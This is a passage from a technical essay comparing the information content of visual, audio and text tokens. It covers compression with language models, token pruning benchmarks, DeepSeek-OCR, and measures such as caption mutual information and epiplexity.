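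These sizes also depend on engineers' choices. A service that streams at a constant bitrate uses as many bytes for an hour-long lecture as for an hour of football. JPEG discards detail that people don't notice but that a model might be able to use. At four bytes per text token, the high-definition stream would count as 156,000 tokens per second, even more than NVIDIA's 125,000.

Researchers have used compressed bytes directly as tokens. *Compressed-Language Models for Understanding Compressed File Formats* (2024) trained language models on the byte streams of JPEG files and found evidence that they could recognise properties of the files, handle damaged ones and generate new ones. For a model that reads one byte at a time, the token count depends on the JPEG's quality setting.

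### Lossless compression with trained models

Lossless compression has to reproduce every bit, so nobody needs to decide which details matter. It works by prediction. A method called arithmetic coding turns any model's predictions into a compressed file whose length is close to

$$-\sum_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) \text{ bits}$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each item that actually came next. This sum is the cross-entropy loss added up over the file, so training a language model is the same as training a compressor.

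In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used this to test Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, with other media. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches of 32 by 64 pixels, and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes.

| Data | Standard compressor | Chinchilla 70B | Bits left per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 23.0% (LZMA2) | 8.3% | 0.66 |
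| Image patches | 58.5% (PNG) | 48.0% | 3.8 |
| Speech | 30.3% (FLAC) | 21.0% | 1.7 |
| Random bytes | 100% (gzip) | 100.8% | 8.1 |

The percentages are compressed size as a share of the original. The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which don't match its own results table. On either set of figures, a text model beat formats designed for pictures and sound. (The percentages leave out the model itself, which takes up 140 gigabytes, so nobody would actually compress one gigabyte this way.)

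After compression, the image patches took up almost six times as many bits per byte as the text, partly because the model had been trained on few images. *scaling laws for llm based data compression*, a forum post, repeated the test on a family of smaller text models called Pythia. It found that going from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters cut the compressed size of text by 34%, but of image patches by only 15% and of speech by 17%.

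*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) trained small models on raw bytes of text, images and audio. The models compressed new audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC, but they did not beat standard compressors on media they had not been trained on.

The best recent image results come from models adapted to pictures. In *WaveLLM*, Yu, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to compress photographs and tested it on the Kodak set, 24 colour images that compression researchers have used for decades. PNG reduced each 8-bit colour value to 4.35 bits, Delétang and colleagues' method to 3.96, the newer format JPEG XL to 2.87 and WaveLLM to 2.51. Even WaveLLM, which needs about a minute on eight graphics cards to encode one picture, leaves almost a third of the original bits.

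The earlier *Understanding is Compression* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports compressing professional photographs by a factor of 6.32, compared with about 3.6 for WaveLLM on a set from the same competition. The two papers report nearly the same ratio for JPEG XL, 2.9 and 3.0, so easier pictures are unlikely to explain the gap. The higher figure needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

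If the 1,024-pixel photograph compresses as well as the average Kodak picture, its possible sizes are:

| Form | Bytes | Text tokens at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 3,146,000 | 786,000 |
| PNG | 1,710,000 | 428,000 |
| JPEG XL, lossless | 1,129,000 | 282,000 |
| WaveLLM | 987,000 | 247,000 |
| JPEG, 2 bits per pixel | 262,000 | 66,000 |
| TiTok codes, from a 256-pixel copy | 48 | 12 |

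### Sensor noise and texture

A camera sensor's readings vary randomly, even when it points at a blank wall. No model can predict this noise, so a lossless compressor has to store it in full. If the lowest two bits of every colour value in the photograph were pure noise, they alone would take up 786,000 bytes, about four-fifths of the WaveLLM file.

Sound recordings give a measurement of this effect. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, trained a model to compress commercial music and ran it on the same songs at three levels of precision:

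| Bits per sample | Compression | Bits per sample after compression |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.4 times | 2.4 |
| 16 | 1.78 times | 9.0 |
| 24 | 1.49 times | 16.1 |

The first 8 bits of each sample compressed to 2.4 bits. The next 8 added 6.6 bits and the last 8 added 7.1, so the model could predict very little of them. Judged by compressed size, the 24-bit version holds almost seven times as much information as the 8-bit version of the same song.

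The advantage of Long and colleagues' models over FLAC shrank as bit depth rose. On average across their datasets, the models compressed audio 217% better than FLAC at 8 bits and 18% better at 16 bits, but 9% worse at 24 bits. Long and colleagues suggest that much of the information in the lowest bits of 24-bit audio is inaudible noise, which a simple compressor already handles about as well as possible.

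High-precision images behave similarly. *The JPEG XL Image Coding System* (2025) reports that lossless compression shrank one set of images by a factor of 6.43, but a set stored at 48 bits per pixel by a factor of only 1.86.

Texture also takes up a lot of bits, and it is harder to dismiss than noise. WaveLLM splits each picture into a tiny thumbnail and successive layers of finer detail. For one Kodak photograph of 768 by 512 pixels, the thumbnail is 48 by 32 pixels and takes up about 2.4 kilobytes. An average Kodak picture takes up 370 kilobytes, so well over 99% of the bits store detail that the thumbnail lacks. Most of that detail is in the finest layer, which has three-quarters of the values. That layer records the position of every blade of grass, but also the lettering on a distant sign, and compressed size counts the bits for both equally. Compressed size is therefore an upper estimate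 of the useful content, and it doesn't show how large the excess is.

### Hiding patches during training

The other approach is to remove tokens. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, a 2021 paper by Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory, describes an influential method that hides a random 75% of the patches in each training image. An encoder receives only the visible patches, 49 out of 196 for a 224×224-pixel image, and a small decoder tries to fill in the missing pixels. After training, developers discard the decoder and use the encoder for other tasks, such as recognising objects, at which it did very well.

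For video, Christoph Feichtenhofer and colleagues found in 2022 that hiding 90% of the patches worked best. BERT, a well-known language model, learned by filling in missing words, with only 15% of its text tokens hidden. More of a video can be hidden because a model can easily copy a missing patch of sky from the patches around it, and consecutive frames are even more alike, whereas a gap in a sentence is hard to fill without understanding the sentence.

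He and colleagues hid 75% of each image's patches because this made filling them in hard enough to be a useful exercise. If too few patches are missing, a model can fill them in by extending nearby lines and textures. The filled-in patches were also blurry, so the visible quarter did not determine the rest. The 75% figure therefore does not mean that three-quarters of an image is redundant, although it is often read that way.

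The encoder also received nearly every patch eventually, because the software gives it a new random quarter of an image's patches on each pass, and the main models made hundreds of passes through the dataset. After 20 passes, the chance that a given patch has never been visible is $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. The experiments therefore don't show that developers could permanently delete 75% of the patches from a dataset and train an equally good model.

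### Pruning tokens in finished models

Most work on removing visual tokens aims to let trained models run with less compute. *AsymVLM* (Feng, Gulhan and Kandemir, 2026) notes that Phi-3.5-Vision receives about 2,500 visual tokens and only 20 to 30 text tokens for a typical test question. Pruning methods delete the visual tokens they estimate to be least important. Merging methods combine similar tokens.

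Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Matters*, compared several pruning methods on eight tests. The best one, their own, gave these scores with the small model Qwen3-VL-4B:

| Test | All tokens | 70% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing photographs (NoCaps) | 66.5 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 64.0 |
| University-level questions (MMMU) | 46.2 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 44.1 |
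| Diagrams (AI2D) | 81.9 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 73.0 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 81.3 | 77.6 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 82.9 | 75.9 | 71.2 | 55.7 |
| Infographics (InfoVQA) | 77.4 | 61.3 | 53.7 | 43.5 |
| Average of all eight, relative to full | 100% | 94% | 91% | 83% |

A model can describe a photograph almost as well with a tenth of the tokens, but it loses a third of its score on charts and over 40% on infographics, where the answer is often a small number or label. Tests involving text and charts were also the most sensitive to token removal in *VPRune* (2026), whose method kept 99.5% of average performance with 20% of the tokens removed and 94.9% with 70% removed.

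The headline percentages slightly overstate the reduction. Kang and colleagues keep some extra tokens through the first half of the language model and remove these at the midpoint, after the model has related the picture to the question. When the reported removal is 90%, the first half still processes 28% of the tokens.

Performance depends on the removal method as well as the number of tokens removed. With 90% of the tokens gone, the best method kept 83% of the full performance, while the five competing methods kept only 61% to 68%. These figures are lower limits on redundancy, because a better method might preserve more.

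Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Prune?*, looked for the true limit of token removal by using far more computing power to choose which tokens to keep. For each image, they had a leading model write about 34 questions with answers. Starting from an empty set, their search repeatedly added the visual token that most raised the probability of the right answers, until it had kept 30% of the tokens. This took about half an hour per image on a high-end chip, which is too slow for practical use. On 2,226 separate questions about 900 images, the chosen tokens did much better than those kept by existing methods and closed much of the gap to the full set. The gains were especially large on documents, charts, infographics and diagrams, so part of the failure on small print comes from deleting the wrong tokens.

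In document images, much of the redundancy is blank space. *PixelPrune* (2026) removes patches whose pixels can be predicted from other patches. It kept 50% to 57% of the tokens on two sets of document pages, and 73% to 77% on charts and infographics, which have less empty space. Average accuracy across seven tests was 75.3%, compared with 75.5% for the full images. In a smaller model, deleting tokens at random lowered average accuracy to 59.8%, compared with 73.7% for PixelPrune.

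### What the tests ask

The number of tokens a model can discard depends on the question. Feng and colleagues give the example of asking which contributor on a document page came from Lake Placid, New York. The answer is in one entry, so the model can discard the rest of the page. But a model has to look at the whole page to count its boxed illustrations. Training data has to support every question anyone might later ask, so it needs to keep more of the page than any one question requires.

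Many tests also require very little visual information. In *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (2025), deleting two-thirds of the tokens at random lowered the score of one model, InternVL3-8B, by only 2% on a test of whether it reports objects that aren't there, but by 28% on a set of mathematics problems. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (2025) found that shrinking the image worked better on existing tests than more elaborate ways of reducing tokens, and suggests that some of the questions are too easy to reveal differences between methods.

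Models may be able to answer some questions without the picture. *The Cost of Language* (Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that leading models got top scores on a set of questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays. A high score after pruning can therefore come from knowledge the model already had.

Paruchuri and colleagues kept every token but replaced each one with the nearest of 256 averages, which limited it to 8 bits of information. Doing this to the visual tokens partway through the language model lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points across seven models and six tests of visual perception. Doing the same to the text tokens after the image reduced it by 25.9 points.

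That comparison isn't like for like, so it doesn't establish that visual tokens are four times as redundant as text. The replaced text included the question and the answer options, so the models may have lacked the information they needed to do the task. The visual tokens had also passed through several layers by then, and some of their content could already have moved to other positions. Replacing the visual tokens as they left the image encoder lowered accuracy by 22 points. On DocVQA, a test of reading documents, accuracy collapsed whether the researchers replaced the visual tokens or the text.

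### Text rendered as an image

The evidence so far suggests that raw counts overstate the content of images, but a page of text can be an exception. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) trained a model to read pictures of pages using as few visual tokens as possible. A page 1,024 pixels square takes 256 tokens, and smaller versions take 100 or 64.

They tested the two smallest settings on 100 English pages, each with 600 to 1,300 text tokens:

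| Text tokens on the page | Accuracy with 100 visual tokens | Text tokens per visual token | Accuracy with 64 visual tokens | Text tokens per visual token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 98.5% | 6.7 | 96.5% | 10.5 |
| 800–900 | 96.8% | 8.5 | 83.8% | 13.2 |
| 900–1,000 | 96.8% | 9.7 | 85.9% | 15.1 |
| 1,100–1,200 | 89.8% | 11.3 | 76.4% | 17.7 |
| 1,200–1,300 | 87.1% | 12.6 | 59.1% | 19.7 |

The model recovered around 97% of the text at ratios of up to about ten text tokens per visual token, and about 60% at nearly 20. The 60% figure comes from only four pages.

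The result is plausible because a continuous visual token can hold far more information than a text token. A good language model needs about 4 bits to encode each text token, so ten come to about 40 bits, while a visual token can hold thousands. Most image encoders use little of that capacity, and DeepSeek-OCR was trained to use more of it.

Other encoders can use more visual tokens than a page has text tokens. In the same paper's list of document readers, Qwen2.5-VL uses an average of 3,949 visual tokens per page and MinerU2.0 uses 6,790. A page with 1,000 text tokens could therefore take anywhere from 100 to almost 6,800 visual tokens, depending on the encoder.

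The amount of text on a page limits how far its image can be compressed. DeepSeek-OCR reads slides well with 64 tokens, but newspaper pages hold 4,000 to 5,000 text tokens. With 64 tokens, its error on newspapers was 0.94, on a scale from 0 (a perfect copy) to 1 (entirely wrong). The error fell to 0.12 in a mode that cuts large pages into tiles and averages about 800 tokens per page across all document types.

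Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how much of the model's output came from the image and how much from predicting likely text. When they corrupted the words and sentences on the pages so that the language no longer made sense, accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%. Older systems that find and recognise characters in separate steps were much less affected. The model also failed completely at around 10,000 text tokens.

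Guessing from context is a legitimate way to compress text, and every text compressor based on a language model relies on it. But a lossless compressor also stores whatever the model fails to predict. DeepSeek-OCR has no such correction, so it can replace an illegible word with a plausible one. Names, prices and serial numbers are the hardest things on a page to guess, and they are often what the reader needs. The ten-to-one ratio therefore holds for ordinary prose but would be lower for a table of part numbers.

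Pruning also has little redundancy left to remove once an encoder has compressed the image heavily. *RTPrune* (2026) reports that existing pruning methods no longer produced accurate text when they removed only 25% of DeepSeek-OCR's tokens. A developer who reports 100 visual tokens for a page may therefore have almost none to spare, while one who reports 4,000 can prune many of them.

A raw count of visual tokens can understate how much text a collection of document images holds. Wei and colleagues gathered 30 million pages of documents for training. At 1,000 text tokens per page, those pages hold 30 billion tokens of text, but at 100 visual tokens per page they would be reported as 3 billion.

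### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, used a count of bytes in 2024 to argue that models need to learn from more than text. A large language model, he wrote, trains on about 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about a million fibres each, and he assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second:

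$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

That is more than 50 times as much data as the text. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from experience of the physical world, and that text alone won't produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumed rate per fibre. In later talks, LeCun used 1 byte per second per fibre and 30 trillion text tokens of 3 bytes each, which made the visual and text totals about equal. The lower rate has better support. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits per second, or 2.5 megabytes per second for both eyes.

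The main objection to the comparison is that bytes aren't useful information. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in 2024, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how fast people can act on information, using tasks such as typing, playing video games and memorising cards. They arrived at about 10 bits per second. The child's total changes enormously with the choice of rate:

| Rate applied to 16,000 hours | Bytes per second | Total | Compared with 20 terabytes of text |
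|---|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves, 10 bytes per fibre | 20,000,000 | 1,150 terabytes | 58 times |
| Optic nerves, 1 byte per fibre | 2,000,000 | 115 terabytes | 5.8 times |
| High-definition video stream | 625,000 | 36 terabytes | 1.8 times |
| Human behaviour, 10 bits per second | 1.25 | 72 megabytes | 0.000004 times |

None of these rows measures what the child learns. The first three include every flicker of light on a wall. The last measures how quickly adults make choices, and a child could learn much that never shows up in a choice. Token counts don't measure learning either, because they depend on the conversion rate. 16,000 hours of video is 5.5 billion tokens at Gemini's default rate and 7.2 trillion at the rate in NVIDIA's announcement.

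The text can be compressed too. Ten trillion tokens are about 40 terabytes of plain English, which a good model could compress to around 4. The 36 terabytes of streamed video give the child about nine times as much data as that, but most of the video's bytes describe texture.

Children born blind are a harder case for the argument. They receive none of this visual data, yet they learn to talk and reason. This shows that a child can learn most of what children come to know without most of the bytes in LeCun's total, though not that text would be enough, since touch and hearing also supply a lot of data.

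LeCun had already acknowledged that visual signals are more redundant than text, but argued that this is an advantage, because a model that learns by predicting missing data needs the missing part to be related to the rest. Masked autoencoders are partial evidence for this, since they learn to recognise objects from pictures alone and could not do so if the hidden patches were unrelated to the visible ones. But the argument works only for redundancy that takes some effort to discover, such as the way a face looks from a new angle. An hour of video of an empty car park is highly redundant, but a model would have little left to learn from it after the first few minutes.

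## Separating learnable structure from noise

Because compressed size includes noise, researchers have tried two ways of counting only the useful information. One measures how much an image helps a model predict its caption, and the other measures how much structure a model learns during training.

### Predicting a caption with and without the image

Suppose a caption contains the word "dog". A model that hasn't received the picture gives that word a probability of 1 in 100, and a model that has received it gives 1 in 2. The picture made the right word 50 times as likely, which saves $\ln 50$ = 3.9 nats, or 5.6 bits. Adding up the savings over a whole caption, and averaging over many captioned images, gives the mutual information between image and caption:

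$$I(x, y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{1}{p(y)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{1}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is the caption and $p$ is the probability the model assigns. The right-hand side is the model's loss on the caption without the image, minus its loss with the image.

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), using images and text collected through web search. They shrank each image to 32 by 32 pixels and passed it to the model as 3,072 colour values, together with a caption of up to 128 tokens. Some models predicted the caption from the image, and others predicted the image from the caption. For the second group, the researchers compared the loss on the image with and without its caption.

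To measure the loss without the image, the team gave the model a blank one. A model that was not trained on blank images does badly on them, which makes real images look more informative than they are. The team therefore trained each model for another 10,000 steps on an even mix of complete and blanked pairs before measuring. Without this step, the estimated mutual information was about twice as large.

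In both directions, the result grew with the logarithm of model size:

$$I \approx \lambda \log\left(\frac{N}{N_c}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\lambda$ and $N_c$ are constants fitted separately for each direction. Each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount, so progress is slow. The largest text-to-image models used about 10% of the information in the captions. Henighan and colleagues projected that using 20% would take about 3 trillion parameters, 3,000 times as many as a model with 1 billion.

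"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" reports about 8 nats of mutual information between images and their captions for its best models. Its largest captioning models needed 3.4 nats per word of text, so the paper concludes that a 32×32 image is worth only about 2 to 3 words (8 / 3.4 ≈ 2.4).

### How far the "2 to 3 words" result goes

Forecasters later relied on this result, but it applies only to these thumbnails, which are far too small for ordinary lettering to be legible. A photograph 1,024 pixels square has 1,024 times as many pixels.

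The captions also limit the scores, because an image can't share more information with a caption than the caption holds. If a caption has ten words at 3.4 nats each, its image can't score above 34 nats, or ten words, even if it shows a city street full of shop signs. Many images scored well below their limit because much of the text had little to do with the image beside it. A low score can therefore come from a poor caption, a weak model or an image with little content.

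True mutual information is symmetric, since an image carries exactly as much information about its caption as the caption does about the image. Comparing the two directions of prediction is therefore a useful check on the estimates. The text-to-image models gave much larger values than the image-to-text models. Henighan and colleagues suggest that extracting meaning takes much more processing from images than from text. If so, the image-to-text figure partly reflects how poorly small models of 2020 understood images.

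It is also unclear whether the 8 nats come from image-to-text or text-to-image models. The paper attributes them to billion-parameter models and, a few paragraphs later, calls them an image-to-text result. But the largest image-to-text model in its list of settings has only 157 million parameters, and the largest text-to-image model has 679 million. If the 8 nats come from text-to-image models, the image-to-text value must be well below 2 words. If they come from image-to-text models, the same thumbnail would be worth considerably more than 3 words in the text-to-image direction.

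The largest omission is everything the caption doesn't mention. Henighan and colleagues estimated an entropy of about 6,800 nats per image for another collection of web photographs, also shrunk to 32×32. At 3.4 nats per word, a thumbnail is worth about 2,000 words if one counts everything unpredictable in it, and two or three if one counts only what it shares with its caption. The useful content is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from these two numbers.

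Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a small share of the bits can matter a lot. The researchers took models trained to predict pixels and fine-tuned them to name the object in a photograph. Accuracy at naming objects kept improving as model size increased, even when the pixel loss had almost stopped falling. The last small improvements in predicting pixels apparently came with information about what the pictures showed.

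### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer measure that doesn't need captions, called epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"). It measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

The definition imagines sending a dataset in two parts. The first part is a program that captures the patterns in the data and assigns a probability to everything that might appear. The second part records whatever the program failed to predict. A longer program may capture more patterns and so shorten the second part, but it's only worth using if it saves more bits than it adds. Among all programs $P$ that can run within a computing budget $T$, the best is the one with the shortest total:

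$$P^* = \underset{P}{\operatorname{argmin}} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

$X$ is the whole dataset and $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. Epiplexity, $S_T$, is the length of the best program. Time-bounded entropy, $H_T$, is the length of the second part, which contains the content that looks random to this learner.

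A long table of random digits has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("every digit is equally likely") predicts the digits as well as any other, and nearly all the bits go into encoding the digits given that program. One sentence repeated a million times takes few bits for either the program or the data encoded with it, while ordinary prose takes many for both.

The computing budget matters because some data only looks random. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose output no one can distinguish from chance with a practical amount of computing. With unlimited computing, someone could find the program and predict every digit. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for a learner with a realistic computing budget, such output has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

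More compute usually raises epiplexity because the learner can find subtler patterns, but it can also lower it. In one experiment, models predicted the behaviour of a row of cells that change according to a simple fixed rule. At low compute budgets, the models learned increasingly elaborate shortcuts as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, working through the steps one at a time became more effective, and epiplexity dropped abruptly because this method needs only a short program.

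### The area under a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so in practice the program is a neural network. The network's file size is a poor measure of what it has learned, because a billion-parameter network has a billion parameters even if it has trained on only one page. Finzi and colleagues instead estimate epiplexity from the training run.

Their simple method uses the loss on each new piece of data just before the model trains on it. From this it subtracts the loss that the finished model would have on the same piece:

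$$|P| \approx \sum_i \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)} \right)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the $i$-th piece of data and $P_i$ is the model when it reaches that piece. On a graph of the loss, this sum is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. The invented figures below show the calculation for four datasets of 5 million tokens each. The middle columns give the average loss, in bits per token, over each successive million tokens.

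| Invented dataset | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Epiplexity (million bits) | Time-bounded entropy (million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Noisy images | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Random bytes | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 40 |
| One repeated sentence | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The final loss on the prose is 3.0. The earlier losses exceed it by 3.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, which adds up to 4.7 bits per token position, or 4.7 million bits in all. The time-bounded entropy is the final loss times 5 million tokens. The noisy images have twice the entropy of the prose but only about an eighth of the epiplexity, because the model soon learns all it can about them.

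In practice, the measurement takes many training runs. Researchers train models of different sizes on different amounts of data. Among the runs that fit the computing budget, they choose the one with the shortest total description. The budget covers both training the model and running the finished model on the dataset.

Finzi and colleagues call this estimate crude, for two reasons. It is the difference between two code lengths that may both be longer than necessary, so it isn't a guaranteed upper limit. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length could run within the budget.

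### The teacher and the student

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues' stricter method, requential coding, replaces the subtraction with a procedure for rebuilding a trained model (*Requential Coding*, 2026).

A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained "student" model and a shared random seed, so both can make the student generate the same numbered list of sample texts or images. Only the sender has a "teacher", a model that is learning from the real data. At each step, the sender picks one of the student's samples, using a method that makes the picks follow the teacher's probabilities, and sends the receiver that sample's number. Both copies of the student then train on that sample, so they remain identical.

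If the teacher and the student agree, any sample will do and the message costs almost nothing. The further apart they are, the longer the sender has to search the list and the larger the number to send. The average cost is close to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's output using the student's predictions. (The 0.53 bits per toss wasted by coding a lopsided coin as if it were fair is a KL divergence.) The estimate is the sum over all the steps:

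$$|P| \approx \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\left(P_i^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, P_i^{\text{student}}\right)$$

The receiver never gets the original dataset. The student needs typical examples rather than the original ones, so the message doesn't have to encode the random details of the originals.

Researchers who need only the message's length can calculate it without sending the message, which would be far too slow. According to Qiu and colleagues, this calculation takes about 2.33 times as much computing as an ordinary training run. Finzi and colleagues found this strict method typically 2 to 10 times slower than the simple one, whose estimates were usually several times larger. The two methods mostly ranked datasets in the same order, but the paper warns that this agreement isn't guaranteed.

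Both methods also test only the programs that researchers train, which are transformers with a limited choice of sizes and settings. Finzi and colleagues expect the resulting errors to be too small to reverse a large gap between datasets. Qiu and colleagues add that the strict estimate can only grow during training, although models forget some of what they learned earlier. They also found that a larger model can need a shorter code than a smaller one to reach the same loss, so the result depends on the network as well as the data.

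### Web text, chess games and small images

Finzi and colleagues applied the strict method to web pages from OpenWebText, chess games from Lichess, and small images from CIFAR-5M. They used models of up to 160 million parameters and a budget of $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations. The chart's caption lists each dataset as 1 billion tokens, but the main text and appendix give 5 billion, which matches the length of the training runs.

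The web text had the most epiplexity, followed by the chess games and then the images. The images had the most total information, but over 99% of it was random at this budget, mostly because the exact shade of each pixel is unpredictable.

Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total for all three datasets, so the 99% figure doesn't show a contrast with text. Most of the information in the web pages also counted as random. Even a reader who knows English well can't predict which word a writer will choose next.

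The images were also unusual. The researchers converted them to greyscale at 32 by 32 pixels and used one token per pixel, so 5 billion tokens is 4.9 million pictures. The pictures came from CIFAR-5M, a synthetic dataset generated by a model trained on an older collection, so they are a weak guide to files from real cameras. Each text token was a single character, so 5 billion of them come to about 1.1 billion tokens of the usual kind.

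In July 2026, Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison with an improved version of the strict method, again using 5 billion tokens of each kind. Text came first and images second, with random and repeated strings far behind. The two papers share several authors, so this isn't an independent check.

### Extrapolating to a trillion tokens

Current models train on far more data than this, so Finzi and colleagues also extrapolated to 1 trillion tokens and $10^{25}$ operations, about the amount of computing used to train Llama 3 70B. They calculated the area under loss curves predicted by formulas that other teams had fitted, without training any models at that scale. They used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for text and Henighan and colleagues' formulas for images and video, with a correction for how Henighan and colleagues had counted parameters.

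With unlimited computing, the simple estimate becomes

$$S_\infty = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, D_0^{\beta}\, \mathcal{D}^{1-\beta}$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the number of tokens in the dataset, and $D_0$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that describe how the loss falls as training data grows. A smaller $\beta$ means slower improvement. For large datasets it also means more epiplexity, because the model is still learning something new late in training. The constant is 0.285 for text and between 0.40 and 0.82 for images and video.

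The appendix lists these constants rather than the resulting values. Solving its equations for 1 trillion tokens and $10^{25}$ operations gives:

| Data | Tokens per item | Epiplexity (billion nats) | Share of all information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | 55 | 2.8% |
| Images, 64 × 64 pixels, 16 × 16 codes | 256 | 8.8 | 0.21% |
| Images, 64 × 64 pixels, 32 × 32 codes | 1,024 | 8.6 | 0.26% |
| Video, 16 frames, 16 × 16 codes each | 4,096 | 5.0 | 0.43% |
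| Images, 32 × 32 pixels, uncoded | 3,072 | 3.1 | 0.14% |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels, uncoded | 768 | 2.0 | 0.08% |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels, uncoded | 192 | 0.8 | 0.03% |

Text has more than six times the epiplexity of any other row, and uncoded images have the least. Images turned into discrete codes score higher than uncoded ones, which Finzi and colleagues attribute to the tokenizer letting the model concentrate on larger structures. Video scores lower than images with the same resolution and codes, probably because successive frames are similar.

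These comparisons all fix the number of tokens, not the number of pictures. A trillion tokens hold 326 million uncoded 32×32 images but 3.9 billion images at 256 codes each, so the coded dataset has 12 times as many pictures. For a fixed number of pictures, discrete coding can lower epiplexity or raise it. The unlimited-computing formula gives about 6.9 billion nats for a billion uncoded images, 4.4 billion with 16×16 codes and 9.7 billion with 32×32 codes, though the coded pictures also started with four times as many pixels.

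Any conversion factor taken from the table would depend on how the images are encoded and how large the datasets are. Text has 0.055 nats of epiplexity per token. A 64×64 image has 2.2 nats with 16×16 codes, which would make it equivalent to about 41 text tokens, but with 32×32 codes it would be equivalent to about 160. Both figures would change with dataset size because epiplexity grows more slowly than the data does, and at a different rate for each medium. With ten times as much data of both kinds, the figure of 41 would fall by roughly 30%.

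The extrapolation is also long. Henighan and colleagues fitted their video formula to about 100 hours of footage, whereas a trillion tokens at 256 per frame is about 45,000 hours at 24 frames per second. None of the pictures was larger than 64 pixels square. The values come from the simple method, which overstates epiplexity by an amount that may differ between media. Text's lead over images is large enough, and appears in enough separate measurements, to be credible for small pictures, but the exact ratios aren't reliable.

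### Structure and usefulness

High epiplexity means a model has learned a lot, but what it learned may be irrelevant to a given task. Finzi and colleagues state that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task.

In their chess experiment, the researchers formatted the same games in two ways, with the moves followed by the final position, or the final position followed by the moves. The second order is harder to predict because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position. It gave a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. The researchers then trained the models from both orders on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The models that had learned from the second order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

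Both versions contained the same games, so epiplexity depends on the order in which the model receives the data as well as on the data itself. Images have no natural reading order. The CIFAR-5M models read pixels row by row, and another order might have given a different value.

Ordinary language-model training also provides some evidence. ADO, an existing method for choosing training data, favours sources on which the loss is falling fastest. In runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 125 billion tokens, it produced higher epiplexity than standard sampling and better results on a set of language tasks. The higher epiplexity is unsurprising, since the simple estimate also increases as the loss falls. The better results are more informative, but all the data was text, so the experiment doesn't show that a unit of epiplexity from images is as useful as one from books.

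How much a model can learn from data also depends on what it has already learned. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, points out that a learner can get a lot from simulated price histories if it has to discover the simulator's rules, but much less if it already has the simulator's code. Similarly, a model may learn less from photographs if it has already been trained on descriptions of what they show.

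A forecast of data exhaustion should count only the structure that images would add to a model already trained on text. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version of epiplexity that could in principle measure this, and they mention that it could be applied to pretrained language models. However, their comparisons of images and text all start with untrained networks.

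## What training experiments say a visual or audio token is worth

Epiplexity measures how much a model learned from images, but not whether it could have learned the same things from text. Researchers can test this directly by training one model on text plus other data, then working out how much extra text a second model would need to do equally well.

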